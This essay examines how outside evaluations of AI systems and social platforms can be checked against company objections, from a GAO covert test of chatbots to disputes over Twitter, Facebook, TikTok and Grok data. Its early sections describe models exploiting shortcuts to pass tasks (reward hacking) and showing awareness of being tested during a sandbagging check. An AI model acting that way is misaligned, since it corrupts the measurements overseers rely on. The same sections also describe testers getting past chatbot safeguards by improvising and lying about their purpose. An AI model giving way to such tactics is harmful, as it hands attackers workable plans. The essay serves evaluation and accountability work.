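The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, met the same objection in 2026. That spring, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to see whether they would help plan an attack on the public or the electrical grid. The investigators triggered the safeguards of all four but got around them with common techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that within 12 hours, each platform had given them information that GAO judged feasible after doing its own research and consulting experts. On its summary page, GAO said that the information was not new, but that the platforms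 had assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO released the report on November 18, about seven months after the tests. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). They very likely had, but the same techniques might still work on an improved model.

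The best evidence would be new tests of the current versions. Outsiders cannot repeat GAO's tests because GAO withheld details to prevent misuse. GAO could repeat them itself. It could have rerun the prompting stage on all four platforms in under 48 hours shortly before publication, since each had taken less than 12 hours. The companies might also be able to repeat the tests, because GAO shared its findings with those that asked.

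A fair repeat of the test would allow testers as much effort as the original investigators made, instead of only reusing their wording. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators' prewritten prompts failed on every platform, and that the investigators succeeded by improvising in response to the answers. A model that now refuses the successful prompts might still fail against someone who improvises.

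The companies seem to have differed in how much they could check. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. According to Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. If OpenAI had the responses, it probably also had the prompts and could report how its current model handles them.

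OpenAI's count gives a failure rate of 0.9%, but GAO had claimed only that failures occur. As Brinsa points out, almost every answer can be acceptable on its own while the conversation as a whole produces a workable plan. GAO also tested each platform only once and did not disclose which one produced which result, so nobody can use the report to rank the companies.

A finding about an old version still has some value after the developer has fixed the fault. It shows what the public could do with the product at the time, and some businesses may still use the old version through an API. But for a customer deciding whether to use the product today, a convincing repeat of the test on the current version should count for more than the original.

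### Too little help or too much pressure

A model's results also depend on its harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. A model that can save notes and try again after a mistake may finish a long task it would otherwise fail. Results depend too on how much effort the evaluator puts into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do or how it can fail.

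The developer's complaint about a weak harness could excuse some findings but not others. If an evaluator reports that a model answers election questions badly, the lack of a search tool may be to blame. But if she reports that a model can carry out a cyberattack, a weak harness could only have made it look less capable than it is, so the complaint would mean that the danger is greater than she thought.

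OpenAI published advice on these choices in May 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a different test for each kind of claim:

- To measure what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same harness for all or a standard set chosen in advance.
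- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack that the kind of attacker in question could make within a stated budget.

A model's test budget can greatly affect its results. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest budget, so the institute had not found the limit of what the model could do. Such a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so a developer can't use it to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

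OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can be misleading. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5. A success then costs $250 on average, which many criminals could afford.

When an evaluator tests safeguards, the developer would usually complain that the evaluator pushed too hard. Experts at the UK institute found a way of phrasing requests that made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 help with every malicious cyber query in their test. They then built a harness that applied this phrasing automatically throughout long conversations. Few ordinary users would do this, but OpenAI endorses the approach for testing claims that safeguards can withstand experts. It also warns that testing with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is.

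By that standard, GAO's investigators do not seem to have pushed too hard. According to Brinsa, they posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and used individual accounts, starting with free ones and then moving to paid ones on three of the platforms. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours if they found nothing, and they needed less than half that time. A real attacker might well spend longer, and would also lie about the purpose of a request, which Anthropic mentioned.

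Developers sometimes have a better case when the evaluator tested a model without its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed the difference safeguards can make, using four models that were current in early 2025. They gave the models a weapons-related chemistry quiz with questions mild enough not to trigger the filters, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the quiz, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

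A test of knowledge alone would therefore have missed the most important difference between the two products. A developer can fairly raise this objection if the evaluator claims that the public can get the information. The objection fails if her claim is about what would happen after someone stole the model or broke its safeguards. The researchers used the quiz because they had no access to versions without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. They recommend that government institutes receive these versions.

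### Errors in scoring

A test can use the right harness and budget and still produce a misleading score. OpenAI lists several causes, including unsolvable tasks, answers that the model saw during training, and refusals that hide what it could otherwise do. The correction can be large, as it was for METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

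A developer who says that an evaluator overstated a model's abilities could therefore be right, and the estimate could be twice what it should be. The evaluator can usually check this by reading the transcripts of the successful attempts. If she publishes the ones she disqualifies, readers can decide whether they agree. In METR's case, more than half of the original estimate depended on whether those attempts were counted.

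Other errors are harder for an outsider to detect, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research checked for this by giving GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores could block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, and in none of the control samples. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had given it access to the reasoning. An evaluator with black-box access would have seen only the correct answers and had less reason for caution.

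### Whether the guidance helps evaluators or developers

OpenAI's advice would improve many tests. It encourages evaluators to look harder for dangerous abilities, which could produce results that embarrass OpenAI, although high scores can also help it sell models. Publishing the advice also makes it harder for the company to change its standards when it dislikes a result. If a developer has said publicly that safeguards should face the strongest credible attack, it can't easily dismiss a finding on the grounds that the attacker was skilled.

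Developers could also use the advice as a list of reasons to reject findings. OpenAI wants reports to describe the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, the number of attempts, and the tokens, time and cost involved. It also wants them to explain how the evaluators elicited the result and checked it for errors. Few small organisations will manage all of that. The ACLU's entire Rekognition test cost $12.33. Evaluators can also have good reason to leave details out, as GAO did when it withheld some of its methods, and OpenAI makes an exception for security and confidentiality.

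The developer also holds some of the information evaluators need. OpenAI has shared reasoning records with METR and Apollo since GPT-5, and says it gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models. An uninvited evaluator may receive neither, and it would be unfair for OpenAI to criticise her for omitting checks that required its help.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in one of its recommendations. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing models from different companies. The first request is reasonable, since many of its customers use Codex. But in comparisons, a harness built by OpenAI might suit OpenAI's models best. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the comparison in a rival's harness and seeing whether the ranking changes.

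OpenAI says this advice does not settle how to test for misalignment, where the concern is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Its recommendations for safeguards also assume an attacker, so they don't suit tests of whether an alert reaches a parent or a voter gets the right deadline. For those tests, ordinary questions from an ordinary account are the right method, and a developer who complained about the lack of expert elicitation would be applying the wrong standard.

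A missing detail in a report matters only if knowing it could change the conclusion. An unknown token budget would undermine a claim that one model is more capable than another, but would barely affect a claim that a chatbot once gave dangerous help. The figures developers give in reply can also lack important details. To interpret OpenAI's figure of three poor responses out of 325, a reader would need to know how the company chose the 325 responses and whether its reviewers read them individually or as whole conversations.

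## Checking the objection that only the company has the real data

A company can accept that an evaluator tested the right product with the right settings and still object that her sample doesn't reflect real use. It then cites a figure from its own records, such as the share of all responses that were harmful. This can be a strong reply, because calculating that share requires the total number of responses, which often only the company can count. But if the company doesn't publish its method, nobody else can recompute the figure to check it. Social media companies were making this objection well before chatbots became popular.

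### Twitter's spam accounts

In May 2022, while Elon Musk was buying Twitter, he demanded proof of its claim that fewer than 5% of its users were fake. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, tweeted that "we don't believe that this specific estimation can be performed externally", because it required private information that Twitter couldn't share (Fortune, 2022). He may have been responding to an outside estimate by the research company SparkToro, according to Silicon Republic.

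Agrawal had a good argument about the denominator. Twitter calculated its figure from the accounts it counted as active on a given day, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones those were. Surge AI's *How would you measure the prevalence of Spam/Fake accounts on Twitter?* explains that this matters because many real people only read, while spam accounts must act in public to achieve anything. Suppose 1,000 accounts are active and 50 are spam. If all 50 spam accounts post but only 200 of the 950 real users do, an outsider who samples accounts that post will find that 20% are spam (50 out of 250), when the true share is 5%.

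Private information could raise or lower an estimate of how many accounts are spam. Agrawal said that many real people's accounts "look fake superficially", while some fake accounts look real until someone sees their private details. Surge AI also points out that people disagree about what spam is. For example, reviewers might differ on whether an account that automatically posts newspaper headlines counts.

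None of this shows that Twitter's own figure was right. In its financial filings, Twitter described the figure as an estimate from an internal review of a sample of accounts and warned of "inherent challenges" in measuring usage, as Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) pointed out. A month before Agrawal's thread, the company had admitted to overcounting its active users for years, its second such admission, according to TechYes. Overcounting users makes a given number of spam accounts look like a smaller share. This would barely have changed a figure of 5% unless the overcount was large, but Twitter had still miscounted the denominator despite having all the records.

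Agrawal said that Twitter had given Musk an overview of its method. An overview is enough to criticise an estimate but not to reproduce it. Twitter could have let an auditor, under a duty of confidentiality, classify a random sample of the accounts it counted, using the same private information as its own reviewers. A sample of 5,000 would have measured a share near 5% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Musk got the records when he bought the company that October, but most evaluators need a way to get access without buying the company.

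### What people see on Facebook

Facebook disputed which quantity to measure. In 2016 it bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed posts' engagement, meaning likes, comments and other interactions. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, used it to list the posts with the most engagement and consistently found right-wing pages at the top, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Facebook argued that reach, the number of people who see a post, was a better measure. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it also said that politics made up about 6% of what people saw on Facebook.

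Ranking posts by engagement and ranking them by reach can give opposite results. If 1 million people see an angry political post and 10% of them react, it gets 100,000 reactions. If 10 million people see a recipe and 0.5% react, it gets only 50,000. Roose's lists were therefore good evidence of what people reacted to but weak evidence of what most people saw. The 6% figure also left open how much people saw from the pages on Roose's lists. At that rate, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see 12 political ones, but any number of those 12 could have come from those pages.

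In August 2021 Facebook published its first Widely Viewed Content Report, which listed the most-viewed posts, links and pages in the United States from April to June. The top posts were mostly harmless, such as recipes and cute animals. The most-viewed link, with 87.2 million views, led to an obscure site that charged people to spend time with former Green Bay Packers players, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing*. This odd result raises the question of what Facebook counted as a view. If a link counted as viewed whenever a post containing it appeared on someone's screen, the figure would reflect the popularity of the posts rather than interest in the site. A list of top posts also can't show how common a subject is, since political content might be spread over many thousands of posts, each with too few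 views to make the list.

Within days, the *Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March and held it back. Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts* describes internal emails in which executives worried that the report would make the company look bad. The most-viewed link that quarter was a news article suggesting that a coronavirus vaccine had killed a Florida doctor. Facebook then published the report, and its spokesman Andy Stone said the criticism "wasn't unfair", according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Releases Transparency Report After Criticism* (2021). In a tweet quoted by Tech.co, he attributed the delay to "key fixes to the system we wanted to make".

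Both explanations could be true. Either way, a reader who saw only the second quarter would have got a more flattering picture than one who saw both, even if every number was accurate. Facebook could have avoided the suspicion by committing in advance to publish every quarter and to note any known faults in the data.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. The tool did not measure reach, but anyone with access to it could rebuild Roose's lists, while outsiders had no way to rebuild Facebook's.

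### Comparing hashtags on TikTok

In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute at Rutgers University published a study that compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram and criticised TikTok. Its researchers used the Creative Center, a TikTok tool that shows how popular hashtags are. TikTok soon restricted the tool's search to the top 100 hashtags in each industry. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said some people had "misused the Center's search function to draw inaccurate conclusions".

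Such comparisons require care because they depend on each platform's total number of posts, which is private. Suppose a political hashtag has a tenth as many posts on TikTok as on Instagram. TikTok might be suppressing the hashtag, but it might also have fewer posts overall or users who care less about the subject. Instagram is also several years older, so an all-time count would include posts about events from before TikTok existed.

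Researchers can deal with some of these problems themselves by comparing the same months on both platforms and using unrelated hashtags as a baseline. If hashtags about pop stars are twice as common on Instagram, for instance, only a fivefold difference in the political hashtag needs explaining. To separate suppression from lack of interest, researchers would need to know how often TikTok showed people each post with the hashtag, compared with similar posts on other subjects. TikTok is in the best position to supply those figures.

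By restricting the search, TikTok made its own objection harder to verify and did not correct the study's conclusions. The Creative Center had been one of the few public ways to track the popularity of particular hashtags, according to Engadget's *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*. If the researchers had made a mistake, other people could have used the tool to find it.

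### Meta's share of sexual responses

Meta made a similar argument about AI in 2025. After the *Wall Street Journal* tested its companion chatbots, Meta said that sexual content made up 0.02% of responses to users under 18. Information Age reported that a spokesperson also referred to people who "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Meta could have searched its records to find out whether real teenagers have conversations like the *Journal*'s.

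The numerator of the 0.02% figure depends on what Meta counted as sexual. Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but not to describe sexual actions to them in role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta said the rules conflicted with its broader policies and that it had changed them. If its staff used the same distinction to calculate the 0.02%, they would not have counted a sensual conversation with a 13-year-old.

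The denominator could also make the problem look smaller than it is. Teenagers who signed up with an adult's birth date might not be counted. And if Meta counted every response, including help with homework, the overall rate could hide a high rate in one kind of conversation. For example, if companion characters produced 1% of all responses but all of the sexual ones, 2% of their responses would be sexual.

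The same share of responses can correspond to very different numbers of affected teenagers. Suppose the chatbots gave one billion responses to 10 million users under 18 in a month. Then 0.02% of those responses is 200,000. If each affected teenager received 40 of them, 5,000 teenagers were affected, but if each received only one, 200,000 were.

| Measure | Hypothetical value | Question it answers |
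|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 0.02% | How likely is a randomly chosen response to be sexual? |
| Number of responses | 200,000 | How much sexual content did the chatbots send to minors? |
| People affected | 5,000 to 200,000 | How many minors received it? |

The share of harmful responses is useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot because it doesn't rise just from more people using the product. More use does increase the number of harmful responses, so a company can truthfully report a falling share while that number grows. Parents are more likely to want to know the chance that their own child was affected, which in this example is between 0.05% and 2% over the month.

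Small detection errors can also distort a count of rare events. If Meta used a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms in a billion responses, so only half of the 200,000 flagged responses would really be sexual. If the classifier also missed half of the sexual responses, the true number would be 200,000, and the published figure would be correct only because the two errors canceled out.

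### Estimating Grok's images from outside

Outsiders were better able to measure the output of Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXSI) built into X, formerly Twitter. Grok posted images publicly at users' request, so researchers could sample users' real requests instead of writing their own prompts. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress the women and children in photos.

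The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's report, *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), describes a random sample of 20,000 images drawn from 4.6 million. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. The researchers used a separate AI-assisted process with manual checks to identify sexualised images that appeared to show children, and counted 101. They then multiplied both counts by about 231, because each sampled image represented about that many on X.

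The estimate of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 31,000 either way at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool could affect the total more than sampling error does. The researchers reported an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool caught. The score doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. If all the mistakes were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if they were all misses, it would be about 3.3 million.

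The definition leaves more room for disagreement. The researchers counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach picture would qualify. They didn't analyse prompts or original photos, and acknowledged that they couldn't say how many images lacked the subject's consent or had been sexualised to begin with.

Other researchers made similar estimates. For the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to classify images and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026) did a separate study, *Grok Unleashed*, for the nonprofit AI Forensics.

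| Estimate | Images examined | Dates of images | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

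The shares differ, as expected given the different definitions and dates, but all are high, so it would be hard to argue that one group's method created the problem. The results for children vary more. AI Forensics found 30 young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, according to Fortune (2026). That is 0.15% of its sample, compared with 0.5% for the other group. The other group also counted boys and sexual poses, which may explain some of the difference.

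Conger and colleagues got their count of 4.4 million images over nine days from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. A commercial collector might miss some posts, and X could easily supply the correct number. Outsiders also couldn't count the images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so Grok's full total is probably higher.

X and xAI did not respond when the *Times* asked for comment. Eight days before the estimates came out, Musk had written that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero", according to Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026). His statement and the researchers' count could both be true, because he was talking about nudity and their count included swimwear.

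The company's later replies have addressed who is responsible. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, SpaceXSI blamed "bad actors" and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). When a British member of parliament sued, it argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*). X's annual risk reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act don't help either, because none of the three assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

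X could publish the number of images without exposing anyone, so its silence counts somewhat against it. But a company facing lawsuits and regulators has a reason to say little even if its figures are favourable. The British regulator Ofcom moved its investigation of X to the decision stage in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

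Critics can weaken a good estimate by repeating it carelessly. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The original figure was a central estimate, so the true number could be lower, and the figure included images of children in swimwear, which are not necessarily illegal. The company could fairly object to Vergnolle's version on both points, but those objections would not apply to the original estimate.

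Public data also let outsiders check whether X's restrictions worked. By January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026). But the group found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people on January 20.

### Auditing a private figure

A company is right to object that an outside sample gives a misleading rate if the way people gathered it is connected to what they are measuring. Sampling accounts that post overstates the share of spam, because spam accounts post more than real users do. Reporters' tests of a chatbot overstate how often it fails, because reporters go looking for failures. A bigger sample doesn't fix this. In the Twitter example, an outsider who sampled a million accounts that post would still get 20%, with a smaller margin of error. The objection is much weaker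 when outsiders can sample at random from the whole population they are making claims about, as they could with Grok's public images.

Auditors can check a company's figure without reading every response, but they need to plan the sample when the events are rare. If 0.02% of responses are sexual, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about two. An auditor learns more by taking one sample from the responses that the company's classifier flagged and another from those it didn't. A thousand flagged responses would give her a good estimate of how many flags are false alarms.

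Finding out what the classifier missed takes more work. If she reads 10,000 unflagged responses and finds nothing sexual, the rate among them could still be as high as 0.03% (by a standard rule, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the sample size). Even if every flag was correct, the true overall rate could then be 0.05%, two and a half times the published figure. With 100,000 clean responses, the upper limit for unflagged responses falls to 0.003%. She could save time by running a different classifier over the unflagged responses and reading only what it flags, but she would not find anything both classifiers missed.

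Before relying on a private statistic, a reader should ask the company:

- What is the numerator? The company should define what it counted, give examples of borderline cases, and state whether it counted responses, conversations or people.
- What is the denominator? It should give the total as a number and explain which users and products it left out. It should also give the rate for the kind of use that the finding was about.
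- How did it detect the cases? It should publish the false-alarm and miss rates of any classifier, measured on real conversations, and describe how people checked the results.
- Which period does the figure cover, and who chose it? Figures for the periods before and after would show whether the company picked a good month or had already fixed the problem.
- Who could audit it? The company should name someone outside who can draw their own sample from its records and publish the result. If it won't, a court order for usage logs or European data access rules may be the only way to check.

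## Collecting platform data with and without the company's permission

Researchers who doubt a company's own figures can collect data themselves or ask the company for it. If they collect it without permission, the company can reply that the data is incomplete or that the researchers broke its rules to get it. If they ask, they have to work with whatever the company supplies and may not be able to tell whether something is missing. Social media researchers have had both problems, and people who test AI systems have fewer ways to avoid them.

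### Collecting data without permission

Scraping means using software to copy information from a website in bulk. It works well for questions about what people post in public, such as how often ten particular accounts posted last month. But a scraper can copy only what the site displays, so it often can't measure how many people saw each post.

Researchers can also open test accounts, as Common Sense Media did when its testers posed as teenagers. Test accounts are good for comparisons because researchers can give two accounts different ages and otherwise treat them identically. However, a site that adapts to its users may treat a scripted account differently from one that a real teenager has used for years.

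The third method is data donation, in which volunteers install a browser extension that sends researchers a copy of what they see. It can record what real people see without the company's help, but the volunteers may be unlike other users, and their screens also show posts by people who never agreed to take part. The news organisation The Markup used this method in its Citizen Browser project to test Facebook's January 2021 promise to stop recommending political groups. The project found that Facebook was still recommending them six months later, according to AlgorithmWatch. The volunteers didn't have to be typical users to prove this, because the claim was only that some of these recommendations continued.

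### The NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook has a public archive of political ads, the Ad Library, but in 2021 it did not show how advertisers had targeted each ad. Researchers at New York University (NYU) got this information from volunteers who installed the researchers' browser extension, Ad Observer. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer and Facebook's explanation of why the volunteer was seeing them. The researchers combined this with data from the Ad Library on a public website, the Ad Observatory.

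About 16,000 people installed the extension, but they saw "a very small fraction" of Facebook's ads, according to project leader Laura Edelson in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021). The researchers therefore couldn't show how political advertisers as a whole chose their audiences. They could still test whether the Ad Library was complete, because any political ad that a volunteer saw but the library lacked was a gap. In *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021), Edelson told Congress that the library was missing more than 100,000 ads. Some gaps were deliberate. For example, Facebook excluded ads from organisations it classed as news publishers and posts that advertisers paid influencers to make.

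Edelson also estimated that Facebook caught about 90% of the political ads that advertisers had failed to declare. One way to make such an estimate is to count how many of the undeclared political ads that volunteers saw are in the library. If volunteers saw 1,000 and the library has 900 of them, it probably has about 90% of all such ads. This assumes that the ads volunteers see are as likely as any others to be in the library, which could be wrong if, for example, Facebook is worse at spotting small local campaigns and few volunteers live where those campaigns run. Edelson called 90% "pretty good", but Facebook carried so many political ads that hundreds of thousands were still missing from the library.

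In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop or face "additional enforcement action", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021). On August 3, 2021, after months of negotiation, Facebook suspended the accounts of Edelson and her colleague Damon McCoy. It also shut down a lead engineer's account, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy.

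Mike Clark, one of Facebook's directors, explained the company's decision in a post, *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). He wrote that the extension had collected usernames, links to profiles and data about people who had not installed it. He said Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", meaning its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

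The FTC disagreed within two days. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Samuel Levine, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". He wrote that it was inaccurate to suggest the order had required the suspensions, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this. He said he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

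Levine's letter settled what the order required, but the extension could still have invaded people's privacy. Outsiders could check, because the researchers had published the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice. Its post *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the extension collected ads, targeting details and related data, but not personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla had encouraged people to install the extension and was hardly neutral, but anyone who distrusted its reviews could do another. Edelson said the people whose data Facebook was worried about were advertisers, whose pages are public. If she was right, the privacy objection was weak. Clark also said the researchers had designed the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems. Mozilla's post does not address that charge, though evading detection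 would not make the data less accurate.

The suspensions cut the researchers off from data that Facebook had authorised them to use, through the Ad Library's programming interface and Facebook's engagement-tracking tool, CrowdTangle. The extension still worked because it ran in volunteers' browsers. Most of the Ad Observatory's data came from the library, so the website shut down, along with a service for groups that monitored hate and misinformation. Edelson took this as evidence that privacy was not Facebook's real motive. Facebook had shown in 2019 that it could block an extension directly, when it stopped a similar tool by the news organisation ProPublica from collecting targeting information. But Facebook may have just applied its usual penalty for breaking its terms. Whatever the motive, researchers elsewhere could see that if they collected data without permission, they might lose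 access to the data they had permission to use.

Clark said that Facebook had offered the researchers a "more comprehensive data set", with targeting data for ads from the 2020 election, and that they had declined it. That data set could not show what political ads Facebook had missed, which was one of the main things the researchers wanted to know, though it may well have been more comprehensive for the ads Facebook had identified as political.

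### Lawsuits and threats over terms of service

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. Starting in March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers shared their feeds through a browser add-on. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if they avoided text in their pictures. Facebook denied both claims. It twice told the group that the research had flaws but, according to AlgorithmWatch, never listed them.

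In May 2021 Facebook changed its argument, saying that the project broke Instagram's ban on automated data collection and that it violated European data protection law because the feeds contained pictures by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, as its published code showed. This only partly answers the objection, because the law counts even receiving and erasing personal data as processing. The group could have avoided the problem by filtering out the pictures in the volunteers' browsers.

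According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat, ended the project in July and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised copies. Facebook denied threatening the group when the Daily Caller News Foundation asked about it. The deletion made it harder to check whether the research had the flaws Facebook alleged.

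X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced. In June 2023 the center had written that Twitter "fails to act on 99% of hate posted by Twitter Blue subscribers", who are paying users. Its researchers had reported 100 hateful tweets and found four days later that Twitter had removed one, according to Capelouto (2023), in *Twitter sues a nonprofit critical of Elon Musk*. Even if those 100 were a random sample, the true removal rate could have been as high as about 5%. The test also would not detect tweets that Twitter left up but showed to fewer people.

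X accused the group of cherry-picking and sued at the end of July. In a blog post from around the same time, X said that more than 99.99% of post impressions (appearances of a post on someone's screen) were "healthy". That figure could be true even if X ignored every report of hateful posts, as long as those posts made up a tiny share of what people saw. To answer the group's claim directly, X would have had to publish how many reported posts it removed or restricted, and how quickly.

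The lawsuit mostly concerned other publications by the group. One, *Toxic Twitter*, used scraped tweets to study ten accounts that Musk had reinstated, and estimated that they would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. X alleged that for others the group had borrowed another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a company that X licensed to analyse its posts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), X called the data both improperly obtained and "limited, selective, and incomplete". X could have tested the $19 million estimate against its own advertising records.

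X sued for breach of contract, among other things, but not for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. A contract claim does not require that proof, yet X sought at least tens of millions of dollars that it said it had lost because advertisers read the reports. If such claims succeed, a researcher who breaks a site's terms could have to pay for the damage done by an accurate finding.

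The court dismissed the suit in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," the judge wrote. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had supported the defendants in court, the judge found that X could not use a ban on scraping to avoid the high standard for defamation. The judge relied on a California law that lets defendants quickly end meritless suits over free speech, according to Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024). X continued to call the research misleading and the data illegally obtained. The ruling didn't settle whether the reports were accurate, because the court had taken X's factual allegations as true to decide the motion.

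X appealed, arguing that the lower court had turned "vanilla" contract claims for economic losses into a defamation claim that X had never made (MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024)). On the other side, the digital rights group EFF (2024) argued that journalists and researchers use scraping to hold powerful companies to account. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's case. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

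### Relying on data from the company

Researchers with permission avoid most of these legal risks, but the company can limit what they measure and publish. Edelson told Congress that users of the Ad Library's interface had to sign an agreement restricting how they shared its data, so they couldn't publish what others would need to reproduce their work. She also complained that CrowdTangle left out how many people saw each post, which Facebook could easily have included. Facebook had criticized Kevin Roose's lists for not including that same number.

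Authorised data can also be wrong. AlgorithmWatch reported that almost half of the British ads in the Ad Library disappeared a few days before the December 2019 general election. A more serious error affected Social Science One, a partnership that the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily announced in 2018. Facebook was to provide data, foundations to fund the research, and independent academics to choose the researchers. Facebook struggled to release the data without exposing its users, and the main data set did not arrive until February 2020. It covered web links shared on Facebook, with random noise added to the counts to protect privacy.

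In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that this data did not match the figures in Facebook's own report on widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, because it included only those whose political leanings Facebook could infer. By then, researchers had worked with the data for well over a year, believing it covered everyone.

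The missing users were probably less interested in politics than the included ones, which would distort many results. Suppose politics makes up 10% of what the included half sees and 2% of what the missing half sees. If both halves see the same amount of content, the true share is 6%, but a researcher using the data would report 10%. Leaving these users out would make Facebook look more political than it was, which is a reason to believe the company's explanation that the omission was a mistake. Giglietto found the error by comparing the data with a second source. Adding more researchers to the partnership would not necessarily have exposed it, since they would all have received the same data.

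### Meta's 2020 election studies

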